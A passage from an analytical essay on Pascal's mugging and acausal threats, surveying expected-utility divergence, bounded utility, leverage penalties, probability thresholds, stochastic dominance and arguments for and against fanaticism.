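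Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every untried input fails to converge. A computable utility function therefore gives convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

The proof uses a function that outgrows everything a computer can calculate:

1. Number all possible programs. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before it stops.
2. No computable function F can stay above B for every n. If one did, someone could write a program that finds its own number p in the list and prints F(p). Since this program is among the first p, B(p) would be at least F(p), which is a contradiction. De Blanc extends this to show that B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.
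3. Turn each program that prints a large number into an environment. The environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, then produces an outcome whose utility is at least that large, whether good or bad. The conversion is mechanical, so there is a computable function q such that the nth environment's weight is at least 1/q(n).
4. B exceeds q infinitely often. Infinitely many environments therefore have a utility at least as large as 1 divided by their weight, so each of them adds or subtracts at least 1. The terms of a convergent series must shrink towards zero, and these do not.

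A commenter under Christiano's *Impossibility Results for Unbounded Utilities* (2022) sketches a shorter route to the same result. A program tosses a coin until it lands heads, say on toss n, and then searches through possible outcomes for one at least as bad as losing 2<sup>n</sup> days. It stops at toss n with probability 1/2<sup>n</sup>, so each n adds at least one day to the expected loss. If the prior gives the program a weight of 2<sup>-200</sup>, the expected loss is at least 2<sup>-200</sup> × (1 + 1 + 1 + ...), which is still infinite. This is a version of the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing gamble with an infinite expected payout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* calls it absurd that a rational agent should pay millions to play.

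*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the theorem to an agent that acts and observes forever. The agent chooses a policy, and its utility depends on the entire sequence of its observations.

| Which outcomes have no limit | Expected utility of every policy |
| --- | --- |
| Good ones only | Infinite or undefined |
| Bad ones only | Minus infinity or undefined |
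| Both | Undefined |

A victim who fears unlimited penalties but expects only limited rewards is in the second row. Obeying and refusing both have an expected utility of minus infinity at best, and the difference between two infinities is undefined. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* (2025), a defence of bounded utility, extends the many-gods objection to every possible action, so that even giving all your money to an imaginary charity called Effective Evil would be infinitely good.

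The theorem therefore undermines the threat as well as the usual reasons for refusing it. Alex Mennen makes this point in *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, addressing readers who had concluded that people should pay the mugger. The calculation favours paying only if the victim considers a hand-picked, finite set of possibilities, and a different set can favour refusing.

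De Blanc thinks his most questionable assumption is that utility depends only on what the agent observes. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family rather than the family itself. The assumption fits a victim who is afraid of being one of the alien's copies, since that victim fears its own future experiences, but not a victim who is sure of being the original and pities copies in another branch.

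### Totals that depend on the order

Adding counter-threats makes some of the terms negative, which creates a further difficulty. Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing Expectations*, illustrate it with the Pasadena game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this first happens on toss n, the player receives 2<sup>n</sup>/n dollars when n is odd and pays 2<sup>n</sup>/n dollars when n is even. The probability of stopping at toss n is 1/2<sup>n</sup>, so the expected value in dollars is

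1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + ... = ln 2, or about 0.69

Now take the same terms in a different order, with two negative terms after each positive one:

(1 − 1/2) − 1/4 + (1/3 − 1/6) − 1/8 + (1/5 − 1/10) − 1/12 + ...

Working out the brackets gives 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − 1/12 + .... Each term is half the corresponding term of the original series, so the total is now about 0.35, even though the rearrangement still uses every original term exactly once. Other orders can give any total, including infinity and minus infinity.

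To apply this to threats, suppose odd-numbered threateners punish refusal and even-numbered ones punish obedience. The nth threatener has a weight of 1/2<sup>n</sup> and a penalty of 2<sup>n</sup>/n days. If doing X takes half a day, the victim should do X according to the original order and refuse according to the rearranged one. Listing threateners by program length would fix an order for one machine, but another machine would list them differently.

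Kenny Easwaran suggested a way to value the game without choosing an order. He proved that the average payout over many plays is very likely to be close to ln 2 dollars, and proposed valuing a single play at that figure. In *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, Sprenger and Heesen (2011) object that this relies on neglecting unlikely results, and that the game would look wonderful if only large losses were neglected and terrible if only large gains were. The long-run average is also little help to a victim who makes one decision about threateners that either exist or don't.

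The Pasadena game is a milder failure than de Blanc's series. The game's terms shrink towards zero, so at least some orders give a finite total. No order gives one for de Blanc's series, because infinitely many of its terms are at least 1 in size. *Putting Expectations in Order*, Alan Baker's reply to Nover and Hájek, describes a game with this worse problem, the Alternating St. Petersburg Game. It produces the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ..., whose running total switches between 1 and 0 for ever.

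Christiano shows that the trouble does not come from adding up utilities in the wrong way, since it arises even for an agent that only compares gambles. Suppose threateners alternately punish refusal and obedience, with penalties of 1, 3, 9 and 27 days and so on, and probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 and so on. Compared with refusing, doing X then has these expected gains and losses in days:

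+1/2, −3/4, +9/8, −27/16, +81/32, ...

If we pair the terms from the start, the sums are −1/4, then −9/16, and every later pair is also negative. Doing X is therefore a mixture of gambles that are all worse than refusing. If we leave the first term alone and pair the rest, we get +1/2, then +3/8, then +27/32, and every later sum is also positive, which makes the same act a mixture of gambles that are all better than refusing. Christiano's argument needs only the principle that a mixture of gambles is better than an alternative if every gamble in it is better, and worse if every one is worse. It doesn't assume that utility depends on observations, so it also covers the victim who pities distant copies.

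The victim could still ignore the threats if each were cancelled by an exact counterpart, as with the demand to flush a straw down a toilet. A mugger who speaks to his victim breaks this symmetry because people keep their word more often than chance would predict, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's 2007 post pointed out. Yudkowsky adds in *Pascal's Muggle* that nothing in mathematics requires the two sides to balance. With 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, a difference between them in the thousandth decimal place would outweigh every other consideration.

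### Limiting how bad an outcome can be

De Blanc suggests that the simplest remedy may be a bounded utility function. If no outcome can be worse for the victim than losing L days, refusing has an expected loss of at most the threat's weight times L. The victim can then ignore any threat whose weight is below

cost of X / L

A threatener cannot get around the limit by naming a larger number. The limit also makes every expected utility finite and independent of the order in which outcomes are summed, so threats and counter-threats again have a definite total.

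How much protection this gives depends on L. Suppose that X takes a day.

| The worst outcome is as bad as losing | L in days | Weight below which the victim can refuse | Can a threat with a weight of 2<sup>-100</sup> succeed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One lifetime | 3 × 10<sup>4</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | No |
| The lives of 100 billion people | 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>-16</sup> | No |
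| 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of life | 4 × 10<sup>84</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>-85</sup> | Yes |

About a hundred billion people have ever lived, and Yudkowsky very loosely estimates that the galaxies within our reach could support 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of life. If nothing larger is possible, someone who cares about all of that life equally has a bounded utility function, but the bound is too high to protect them from a 100-bit threat. Even a low bound doesn't protect against a threat with a high weight, such as the one in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior.

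The bound has to come from the victim's own preferences. Sprenger and Heesen find a bound realistic for money, since 10<sup>100</sup> dollars would buy nothing a person could want that 10<sup>50</sup> dollars wouldn't. They also cite Robert Aumann, who argued that an agent with no upper bound would give up a long and happy life for a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of something even better, even though it would otherwise lose everything it values. Aumann thought no rational agent would take that gamble.

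The case is weaker for pain, because it is hard to believe that a second billion years of torture would add almost nothing to the first. A bound also makes an agent reckless once its prospects are bad enough. Suppose the agent treats N days of torture as a loss of

L × N / (N + L)

with L equal to 10<sup>12</sup> days. The loss always grows with N but never reaches L. At 10<sup>15</sup> days of torture, the agent has already lost 99.9% of everything it could lose. Faced with that sentence, it would agree to 10<sup>100</sup> days instead in return for a 1 in 500 chance of going free.

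Sprenger and Heesen concede that bounded utility makes values subjective, since people with different utility functions will value the same game differently. Likewise, two victims who agree about every probability may respond differently to the same threat without either being mistaken. Nover and Hájek reject bounding utility as an answer to their game. Christiano considers it the easiest way out of his own paradox, but admits that people may not be free to choose it, since whether their utilities are unbounded depends on what they prefer. A commenter under his post quotes someone who loves life "without limit or upper bound". Christiano thinks that anyone who keeps such preferences may have to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty.

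A multiverse with a finite total measure would provide a bound on utility that the victim doesn't have to invent. Mennen describes an agent that weights each experience by its measure. If there is a limit to how good or bad a single experience can be, total utility is also limited. A threatener whose worlds make up one part in 10<sup>30</sup> of the multiverse could then affect at most one part in 10<sup>30</sup> of what the agent cares about, however many copies it ran. Mennen doubts that we have strong reasons to believe in such a measure. If the measure is only a matter of preference, Mennen doesn't see why anyone should care less about an experience because of where it happens.

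### Lowering the weight of claims to great influence

Another remedy leaves utility unlimited but gives a threat less weight as the threatened harm grows. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this approach, which Yudkowsky calls a leverage penalty. If an event decides the fate of N people, only a few of them can control it. Yudkowsky allows for up to ten people sharing responsibility for an event and up to ten such events in a person's life, so someone picked at random has at most a 100/N chance of controlling the fate of N people. Multiplying this chance by the N lives at stake gives an expected value of at most 100 lives, whatever N is.

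The leverage penalty must be combined with the usual complexity penalty. With the leverage penalty alone, a 1/N chance of affecting N lives, a 1/(N + 1) chance of affecting N + 1 lives, and so on would each contribute one expected life, and the sum would again be infinite. Yudkowsky expects the sum to converge when both penalties apply. If a 100-bit threatener says it will kill N strangers, the expected loss from refusing is then at most 100 × 2<sup>-100</sup> lives, or about 8 × 10<sup>-29</sup>, which is too small to justify a day's work.

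The leverage penalty can make an agent unable to accept evidence. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers, and the victim still refuses, because nothing a human could observe in a century would overcome odds of 10<sup>10<sup>100</sup></sup> to 1. A colleague later shows the victim simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. The victim rejects them as well, because they would let our descendants create 10<sup>10<sup>100</sup></sup> people, and nobody alive today could have that much influence.

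Smaller claims do not cause this problem. The chance that a random life is one of the 10<sup>11</sup> human lives that might determine 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of future life is around 10<sup>-68</sup>. Overcoming a prior that low takes about 226 bits of evidence, far less than the megabit that Yudkowsky estimates the eyes send the brain every second.

Even for larger claims, the victim can respond sensibly without being convinced. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the chance that he will save N people rises from about 1/N to about 10<sup>9</sup>/N. Paying five dollars then saves a billion lives on average, so the victim's response depends on the strength of the evidence and not on N. Yudkowsky finds it suspicious to pay someone while practically certain that he is lying. He says he would instead conclude that his prior had been wrong, though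 he admits that this isn't consistent Bayesian reasoning. He calls the proposal his best current idea and the problem "wide-open".

*What Is So Wrong with the Dogmatic Solution to Recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger is to be extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. It accepts that an agent whose prior penalises large utilities may still take some long shots, and may meet evidence that overcomes the penalty. A victim of acausal extortion has received no evidence, so the leverage penalty, if it applies to such threats, is strongest against them.

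### Threats against copies of the victim alone

Hanson's argument depends on most of the people at risk being bystanders, which makes it surprising to be the one who decides. In the alien scenario, everyone at risk is a copy of the victim. Suppose the alien runs 10<sup>30</sup> copies and tortures each one that refuses to do X. Each copy decides only its own fate, so none has unusual influence and there is no reason to divide the alien's weight by 10<sup>30</sup>.

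This matters less for a selfish victim, because once the copies greatly outnumber the original, the victim is almost certainly a copy if the alien exists, and running more copies hardly changes its expected loss. To raise the penalty, the alien has to make each copy's torture longer. If we count people, the leverage penalty doesn't cover longer torture, since each copy still controls one person's fate. Yudkowsky says that the argument also works if we count events. Most events in the life of a copy that suffers for 10<sup>30</sup> days would be moments of pain, and only a tiny fraction would be moments of calm decision, so a victim who is sitting comfortably and thinking about the alien would have strong evidence against being such a copy.

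An updateless victim evaluates the policy that all the copies share, regardless of which copy it is. Mennen argues against the leverage penalty with a case of this kind. A being who controls the simulation approaches one copy out of 3↑↑↑3 and will kill all the others unless that copy pays five dollars. By stipulation, no other copy has an experience like this, so nobody can argue that the approached copy is probably one of a deluded majority.

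Mennen's readers objected that he had left out a more likely world with just as many copies, in which ordinary impostors make the same demand. In that world, a policy of paying wastes an enormous amount of money. Mennen answered with a larger world in which many honest beings each control the fate of 3↑↑↑3 copies. His readers could reply with a world of that size full of impostors, and so on without end.

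The table shows this exchange with smaller numbers and invented weights. Paying is counted as a loss of one day, a life is worth 3 × 10<sup>4</sup> days, and impostors approach one in every 10<sup>10</sup> copies.

| World added to the calculation | Weight | Expected effect of a policy of paying, in days | Best policy so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10<sup>30</sup> copies, one honest threatener | 10<sup>-25</sup> | +3 × 10<sup>9</sup> | Pay |
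| 10<sup>30</sup> copies, impostors only | 10<sup>-3</sup> | −10<sup>17</sup> | Refuse |
| 10<sup>60</sup> copies, 10<sup>30</sup> honest threateners | 10<sup>-30</sup> | +3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | Pay |
| 10<sup>60</sup> copies, impostors only | 10<sup>-4</sup> | −10<sup>46</sup> | Refuse |

Each world outweighs all the ones before it, so the best policy depends on where the victim stops. Mennen compares this to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ... adds up to 0 or 1. He concludes that the argument for a leverage penalty can't by itself make the sums converge, because it gives no reason to think the expected number of people is finite.

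Christiano makes a related point in the comments on his own post. If one decision could affect 3↑↑↑3 people, there could also be 3↑↑↑3 people in ordinary situations making the same ordinary choices, so everyday decisions would have stakes just as large. For example, if a victim with many copies wastes a day, every copy that decides the same way wastes one too. This makes the threat less unusual, but the expected utility sum is still undefined.

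### Other ways to make the sums converge

De Blanc lists three alternatives to a bounded utility function. One is for the agent to care about something other than its observations. His theorem doesn't cover such agents, although he suspects that the argument could be extended to some of them. Another is for the agent to have a utility function that no computer can calculate. His example is an agent whose utility equals the Kolmogorov complexity of everything it observes. This utility is unbounded, but its expected value is still finite. The example proves that an exception exists, but people don't want their observations to be as hard to compress as possible, and such an agent would care about being tortured only if it changed the complexity of what it observed.

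His remaining option is to consider fewer hypotheses. The speed prior partly does this. If torturing N copies takes at least N steps of computation, the threat's weight falls at least as fast as its penalty grows. Yudkowsky considered a similar discount in 2007 and called it a hack that solves the problem, but doubted that it was true. It seemed to imply that the galaxies are probably tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computation than real galaxies. The discount also would not help against a threat whose penalty takes little computation to carry out.

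In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) apply the bounded approach to AIXI, the idealised agent that Leike and Hutter studied. They replace its rewards with a utility function over its whole history of actions and observations, and prove that an optimal policy exists if this function is continuous. Continuity means that the agent can estimate the utility of any history as closely as it likes from a long enough opening stretch. Because the agent has finitely many actions and observations at each step, a continuous utility function must also be bounded. Events late enough in a history make almost no difference to the history's utility, so a threatener loses influence over such an agent by postponing the punishment further and further.

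Wyeth and Hutter also show that bounding utility does not guarantee that a best policy exists. In their example, an agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at time t, and 0 if it never does. Its utility never exceeds 1, but it has no best policy, because waiting one more step is always slightly better and waiting for ever yields 0.

Some of the agent's hypotheses are programs that stop printing, so they predict its observations up to some moment and nothing afterwards. Researchers usually interpret this as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as complete ignorance about what comes next, and they examine a rule under which the agent assumes the worst continuation the hypothesis allows. If utility is bounded, this rule gives a finite value, and if the lowest possible reward is zero, it agrees with the usual way of valuing AIXI's rewards. If penalties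 had no limit, there would be no limit to how bad the continuation could be, so any hypothesis that stopped early would count as an infinite threat even if nobody was making one. Wyeth and Hutter note that ignorance about what comes next doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

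## Whether a near-zero weight may be ignored

Most people would refuse to spend a day on a threat with a weight of 2<sup>-100</sup>, and wouldn't ask how large the penalty was, because the chance seems too small to bother with. Bounded utility leads to the same refusal by changing what the victim values. Ignoring the threat outright changes neither values nor beliefs, but it requires a rule about which small weights a rational agent may ignore, and the weight is sometimes not a probability.

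### A small chance and a small share of reality

Suppose there is only one world, and the victim gives a probability of 10<sup>-30</sup> that the alien exists in it. Then almost certainly nobody gets tortured. Now suppose the victim is certain that many-worlds is true, and the alien's branches make up 10<sup>-30</sup> of the whole. Then somebody certainly gets tortured, but only in a very small part of reality. An agent that weights outcomes by their measure expects the same loss in both cases, but a rule for ignoring improbable outcomes directly applies only to the first.

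The rule can cover the multiverse if the victim might be one of the copies, since that may be improbable even if the copies certainly exist. But a victim who is sure of being the original, and who pities the copies, can't call their torture improbable. To ignore the threat, that victim has to say that suffering counts for less in a branch with very little weight. This is a claim about value, but a plausible one, since nobody plans for everything that happens in some branch.

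### How many copies would make up for a thin branch

In the LessWrong discussion of the alien scenario, a moderator advised the worried asker to weight the experiences of counterparts across the multiverse by their measure, so that what happens to one of them in a tiny fraction of reality hardly matters. The asker replied that a threatener in a low-measure branch could compensate by running enough copies.

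Whether it could depends on how one counts copies. Let the worlds that contain the original have a measure of 1, let the alien's branches have a measure of m on the same scale, and let the alien run N copies. If every copy counts as much as an original in an equally thick branch, then

P(I am a copy) = N × m / (1 + N × m)

Alternatively, the copies in a branch share its measure, so each has m/N and the total stays at m. In the table, m is 10<sup>-30</sup>, and X is assumed to take a day and to be certain to prevent the penalty.

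| Copies | Chance of being one, if copies count equally | Penalty at which X breaks even | Chance of being one, if copies share the branch's measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>-24</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> days | 10<sup>-30</sup> |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 days | 10<sup>-30</sup> |
| 10<sup>30</sup> | 1/2 | 2 days | 10<sup>-30</sup> |
| 10<sup>33</sup> | 99.9% | Just over 1 day | 10<sup>-30</sup> |

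With equal counting, the asker is right that copies can make up for a thin branch, but the alien needs about 1/m of them to reach even odds. If m were 10<sup>-100</sup>, the alien would have to run 10<sup>20</sup> copies for every atom in a region the size of our observable universe. Nobody knows what m is, because it is the weight of the alien's branches relative to the victim's own and, as another commenter pointed out, people don't know the weight of the branch they are in. The victim's branch may be very thin too, in which case the alien would need fewer copies.

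The choice between counting and sharing resembles the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory between the two wakings. Each time she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Some philosophers count the three possible wakings equally and answer 1/3. Others answer 1/2, which makes the two tails wakings share the probability of tails.

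Many philosophers favour 1/3, which comes from counting each awakening equally, but equal counting has strange results in extreme cases. Suppose the experimenters would wake Beauty 10<sup>33</sup> times if an event with a probability of 10<sup>-30</sup> occurred, and otherwise once. Equal counting implies that, on waking, she should be 99.9% sure that the event had occurred. The alien's extortion depends on its victim reasoning this way.

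The alien's position is also weaker if measure depends on description length, as it does in the Solomonoff prior. As with Adversaria's simulations, extra copies add almost no measure if a program can pick one out by its number in a list. A branch that makes up 10<sup>-30</sup> of the whole takes about 100 bits to specify, so the alien would do better to put one copy in a place about 100 bits easier to describe than the original's.

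This view also has odd results. Suppose two identical copies wake in different rooms, and one room's description is one bit shorter than the other's. Each copy should be two-thirds confident of being in the room with the shorter description, and should accept a bet that wins $10 there and loses $15 in the other room. When both accept, they lose $5 between them every time.

So the asker's reply works only if copies count equally. There is enough reason to count them equally that a victim shouldn't rely on this being wrong, but the victim can fairly ask where the alien would get 10<sup>30</sup> copies.

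### Treating small probabilities as zero

If the chance of being a threatened copy stays tiny, the victim might ignore any possibility whose probability is below some threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714 as a solution to the St. Petersburg game, according to the blog post *Some thoughts on fanaticism*. Nicholas J. J. Smith revived the idea in 2014. Bradley Monton defended it in 2019 in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that in some situations, people who always maximise expected utility will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason.

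*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) illustrates Monton's point with a story. Satan offers Pascal a toss of a biased coin. If it lands heads, Satan will create an enormous number of happy planets, and if tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years. Satan will return every fifty years with the same offer, about 20 million times. The chance that the coin will ever land heads is one in a googolplex (1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros). When Satan admits that the odds are even worse, he enlarges the prize, and Pascal accepts because the expected value is higher than ever. Everyone then almost certainly suffers for a billion years. Maximising expected utility almost certainly does worst here, however many times the coin is tossed, although people often defend it as the policy that does best in the long run.

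Similarly, someone who obeyed a new threat with a weight of 2<sup>-100</sup> every day would give up their whole life and almost certainly prevent nothing.

A threshold affects decisions but not beliefs, so it avoids the main drawback of giving threateners a prior weight of zero. If a threatener appeared in the sky, its probability could rise above the threshold and the victim could start to take it seriously. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that there are sometimes good epistemic reasons for rounding a very low probability down to zero. That argument suits a threatener whose weight comes entirely from a choice of prior. But a threshold doesn't help an agent whose dogmatic prior gives the threat a weight of 0.99.

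### Trouble with thresholds

The choice of threshold looks arbitrary, but a worse problem is that the rule's result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Pruss (2022) describes a lottery that pays K dollars, where K is a random whole number between −1 and some huge N. The lottery is obviously worth playing. Yet if N is large enough, every outcome has a probability below the threshold, so anyone following the rule would ignore them all.

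A threat can also fall below the threshold when the victim divides it into more specific possibilities. Suppose the threshold is 10<sup>-9</sup> and the victim gives a weight of 10<sup>-6</sup> to an alien that punishes refusal. The victim should then take the alien into account. But if the victim distinguishes 10,000 equally likely dates on which the punishment might begin, each version has a weight of 10<sup>-10</sup>, and a victim following the rule would ignore them all. Conversely, many threateners that are each below the threshold may together exceed it.

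Pruss considers limiting the total probability that an agent may ignore, but then the agent needs to know which possibilities to ignore first. The order matters because ignoring a lottery's lowest prizes makes it look better, while ignoring its highest makes it look worse. Tail discounting, one of several ways of discounting small probabilities that Kosonen examines, ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores the same small amount of probability at each end. Dividing the possibilities more finely then doesn't change the result.

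Tail discounting would protect a victim well. Suppose it ignores the worst outcomes up to a total probability of 10<sup>-9</sup>, and the victim has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an early death, which is as bad as losing 30,000 days. Refusing X adds a 10<sup>-12</sup> chance of torture as bad as losing 10<sup>30</sup> days. Tail discounting then ignores all of the torture and 10<sup>-12</sup> less of the probability of early death. Refusing therefore counts as an extra 10<sup>-12</sup> chance of an early death, an expected loss of 3 × 10<sup>-8</sup> days, even if the threatener names a larger penalty.

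Other objections apply even to tail discounting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* says that simple thresholds can violate dominance, the principle that one should choose an act that is sometimes better and never worse. If doing X requires no sacrifice and would remove a 10<sup>-12</sup> chance of torture, a simple threshold of 10<sup>-9</sup> makes doing X no better than refusing. An agent could use the ignored probabilities to break ties, but would then obey any threat that demanded no sacrifice, unless a counter-threat was just as likely.

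Kosonen thinks the hardest problem is a money pump, a series of choices that each look good to an agent but together leave it certainly worse off. Suppose the threshold is 10<sup>-9</sup> and a test tomorrow has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding signs of a threatener. If it finds any, refusing X will carry a 10<sup>-8</sup> chance of a penalty of 10<sup>9</sup> days. The agent has already promised to spend a day on X if the test is positive.

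1. Today, breaking the promise carries only a 10<sup>-11</sup> chance of the penalty, which the agent ignores. Keeping it costs a thousandth of a day on average, or 86 seconds. The agent gladly spends a minute getting out of the promise.
2. If the test is positive, refusing carries a 10<sup>-8</sup> chance of the penalty, which is above the threshold. The expected loss is ten days, so the agent does X after all.

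The agent has wasted a minute whatever the test result. It could avoid this by making a plan at the start and sticking to it, which is called resolute choice. An updateless agent does much the same. But an agent that applies the threshold to its original prior and never reconsiders will ignore a threatener even if it appears in the sky.

Another objection is that small risks add up, so a policy of ignoring each one can leave someone almost certain to suffer a disaster. This is a serious worry for traffic safety, where *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats each use of a seat belt as part of reducing one overall risk. It matters much less for one person refusing a remote alien's threats. Refusing a new threat with a weight of 2<sup>-100</sup> every day for 80 years gives a total risk of about 2 × 10<sup>-26</sup>. If all the threats come from the same alien, the total is smaller still, because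 every threat depends on whether that one alien exists.

### What uncertainty about the rest of the world permits

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, derives a similar permission from stochastic dominance, without a fixed threshold. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Almost everyone agrees that choosing a dominated option is irrational. Tarsney proposes that avoiding dominated options is the only requirement of rationality, so any undominated option is permissible.

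This looks far too permissive. A gamble that saves two lives or loses one, with equal chances, doesn't dominate doing nothing, since doing nothing is more likely to avoid a loss. But an agent may care about the total value in the world and be very unsure how much there is already. The gamble's results are then spread across a wide range of totals. If the background probabilities never change by more than a factor of two over a range of three lives, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching any given total, so the agent must take it.

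Tarsney proves that the option with the higher expected value dominates when there is enough background uncertainty of a suitable shape. He also proves that dominance is harder to achieve when that option's advantage depends on small chances of extreme results. In his example, the agent is 95% sure that the background total lies within a range of 1,000 lives. One gamble has a 50% chance of losing a life and some chance of saving others.

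| Lives it might save | Chance needed for a higher expected value | Chance needed to dominate doing nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.3% |

In the ordinary case, dominance requires almost exactly what expected value does, but in the extreme case the agent may decline until the chance is about twelve times the expected-value threshold.

The same reasoning applies to threats. Suppose X loses one life and refusing carries a chance p of a vast loss. Complying prevents a given total from being reached only if the background would have exceeded that total by less than one life. If half the background probability lies within a range of a billion lives, the chance of this is about one in a billion for totals near the middle. Refusing lowers the chance of reaching any total by at most p, however vast the loss. So if p is well below one in a billion, refusing gives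 a better chance of reaching some totals. Complying then doesn't dominate, and the victim may refuse.

The limit is roughly the loss from doing X divided by the width of the background uncertainty. If X takes a day, or about 1/30,000 of a life, the limit falls to around 3 × 10<sup>-14</sup>. A threat with a weight of 2<sup>-100</sup> is still far below it. Because the limit applies to the total probability of punishment, splitting the threat into smaller possibilities makes no difference.

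The protection weakens as the agent becomes less certain about the world. If the background range is wider than about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> lives, the victim could have to spend a day obeying a threat with a probability of only 2<sup>-100</sup>, provided the penalty is large enough. Tarsney thinks the true range is probably much wider than a billion lives, since nobody knows how large the universe is. Anyone who believes in a multiverse big enough to contain the alien has reason to use an even wider range, so the people most likely to worry about the alien get the least protection. Tarsney leaves open what to say if the world is infinite.

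A selfish victim is better able to ignore unlikely threats. If half of their uncertainty about their own future covers a range of 10,000 days, they may refuse to give up a day for any threat with a probability below about 1 in 20,000.

### The case for giving way to tiny probabilities

In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that any probability, however small, can outweigh a certain gain or loss if enough is at stake. On this view, a threat given any weight above zero makes obeying the better choice if the penalty is large enough. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that rejecting the view has worse consequences than accepting it.

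His best-known argument, as *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism* explains it, starts with a lottery and changes it repeatedly. Each step multiplies the chance of success by 0.999999 and makes the prize far larger. Every step looks like an improvement, so the last lottery must be better than the first, even though after enough steps the chance of winning anything is as small as one likes.

This becomes an argument about threats if we start with a certain loss of ten days, which the victim can avoid by spending one day on X. The victim should clearly do X. If we lower the chance of the loss by one part in a million and double its size, refusing seems to become worse. After about 69 million such steps, the chance has fallen to 2<sup>-100</sup> and the penalty is ten days doubled 69 million times. If every step makes refusing worse, the victim should still do X. To reject this conclusion, the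 victim must either find a step at which doubling the penalty doesn't make up for a drop of one part in a million in its probability, or deny transitivity, the principle that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024), Beckstead and Thomas argue that every view must be reckless, be timid or give up transitivity. A reckless view lets tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs outweigh anything else, and a timid one sometimes rejects a vastly larger payoff because its probability is slightly lower. They also define versions of both for bad payoffs, and these apply to threats. A timid victim can refuse the alien, but at some point must treat one penalty as worse than another that is incomparably larger and only slightly less likely.

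The encyclopedia entry gives another argument, adapted here to losses, which is more persuasive when the victims are other people. Suppose that X takes ten days from one person chosen at random out of n, while refusing carries a 1/n chance that a threatener takes eleven days from all of them. Each person expects to lose 10/n days if someone does X and 11/n days if nobody does. Everyone therefore has reason to want X done, even when n is so large that doing X means accepting a certain loss to avoid a tiny chance of an enormous one. Someone who refuses on the group's behalf has to explain why a choice that is worse for each member is better overall.

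Wilkinson also objects to approaches that make practical judgements depend on remote events the agent can't affect. Tarsney's approach does this, because whether a victim may refuse a day's work can depend on how many galaxies the victim thinks there might be. Tarsney replies that the case for avoiding dominated options is much stronger than our intuitions about such examples.

Fanaticism has problems of its own. A fanatic may consider a gamble worse than all of its possible results. If a threatener set its penalty by playing the St. Petersburg game, the fanatic would accept any fixed loss to avoid the gamble, even though the actual penalty is certain to be finite. Fanatics also sometimes pay to avoid information, and make series of choices that are certain to leave them worse off. Money pumps are therefore a problem for fanatics as well as for defenders of thresholds. Barrett's *In Defence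 of Moderation* concludes that some of the arguments for fanaticism defeat only the less plausible moderate views, and that the rest raise problems for fanatics too.

A threat may only slightly change a probability that is already substantial, which complicates the moderate view. *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes Tarsney's argument that real choices are usually like this, and that a general refusal to care about tiny changes conflicts with very plausible principles. If rival threateners give the victim about a 30% chance of punishment whatever the victim does, obeying one of them might lower that chance by 10<sup>-30</sup>. Neither probability is small enough to ignore, so a rule that lets the victim ignore small probabilities doesn't by itself cover the difference between them.

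In a later book, Tarsney (2026) argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and of its opposite. This seems the most defensible response to the alien too. A person can ignore a 2<sup>-100</sup> threat without making a mistake, but nobody has shown that obeying it is always a mistake.

In a reply to the Effective Altruism Forum question *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, Wilkinson speculated that an agent that maximises expected value could probably avoid Pascal's mugging with a richer rule for strategic interactions. He had no specific rule to offer. The idea fits threats better than natural dangers such as asteroid strikes, which don't depend on whether the victim would give in.

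### When many agents decide alike

So far, the victim has treated the decision as affecting one person. In a large enough world, many agents may be so similar to the victim that they all make the same choice. An updateless agent choosing a policy may therefore regard itself as choosing for all of them. Kosonen discusses a related idea called collective difference-making, on which agents consider what a whole group's choices would achieve.

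Suppose K agents decide alike, and each has an independent chance w of facing a threatener that punishes refusal. The chance that at least one of them is punished if they all refuse is

1 − (1 − w)<sup>K</sup>, or about 1 − e<sup>−Kw</sup>

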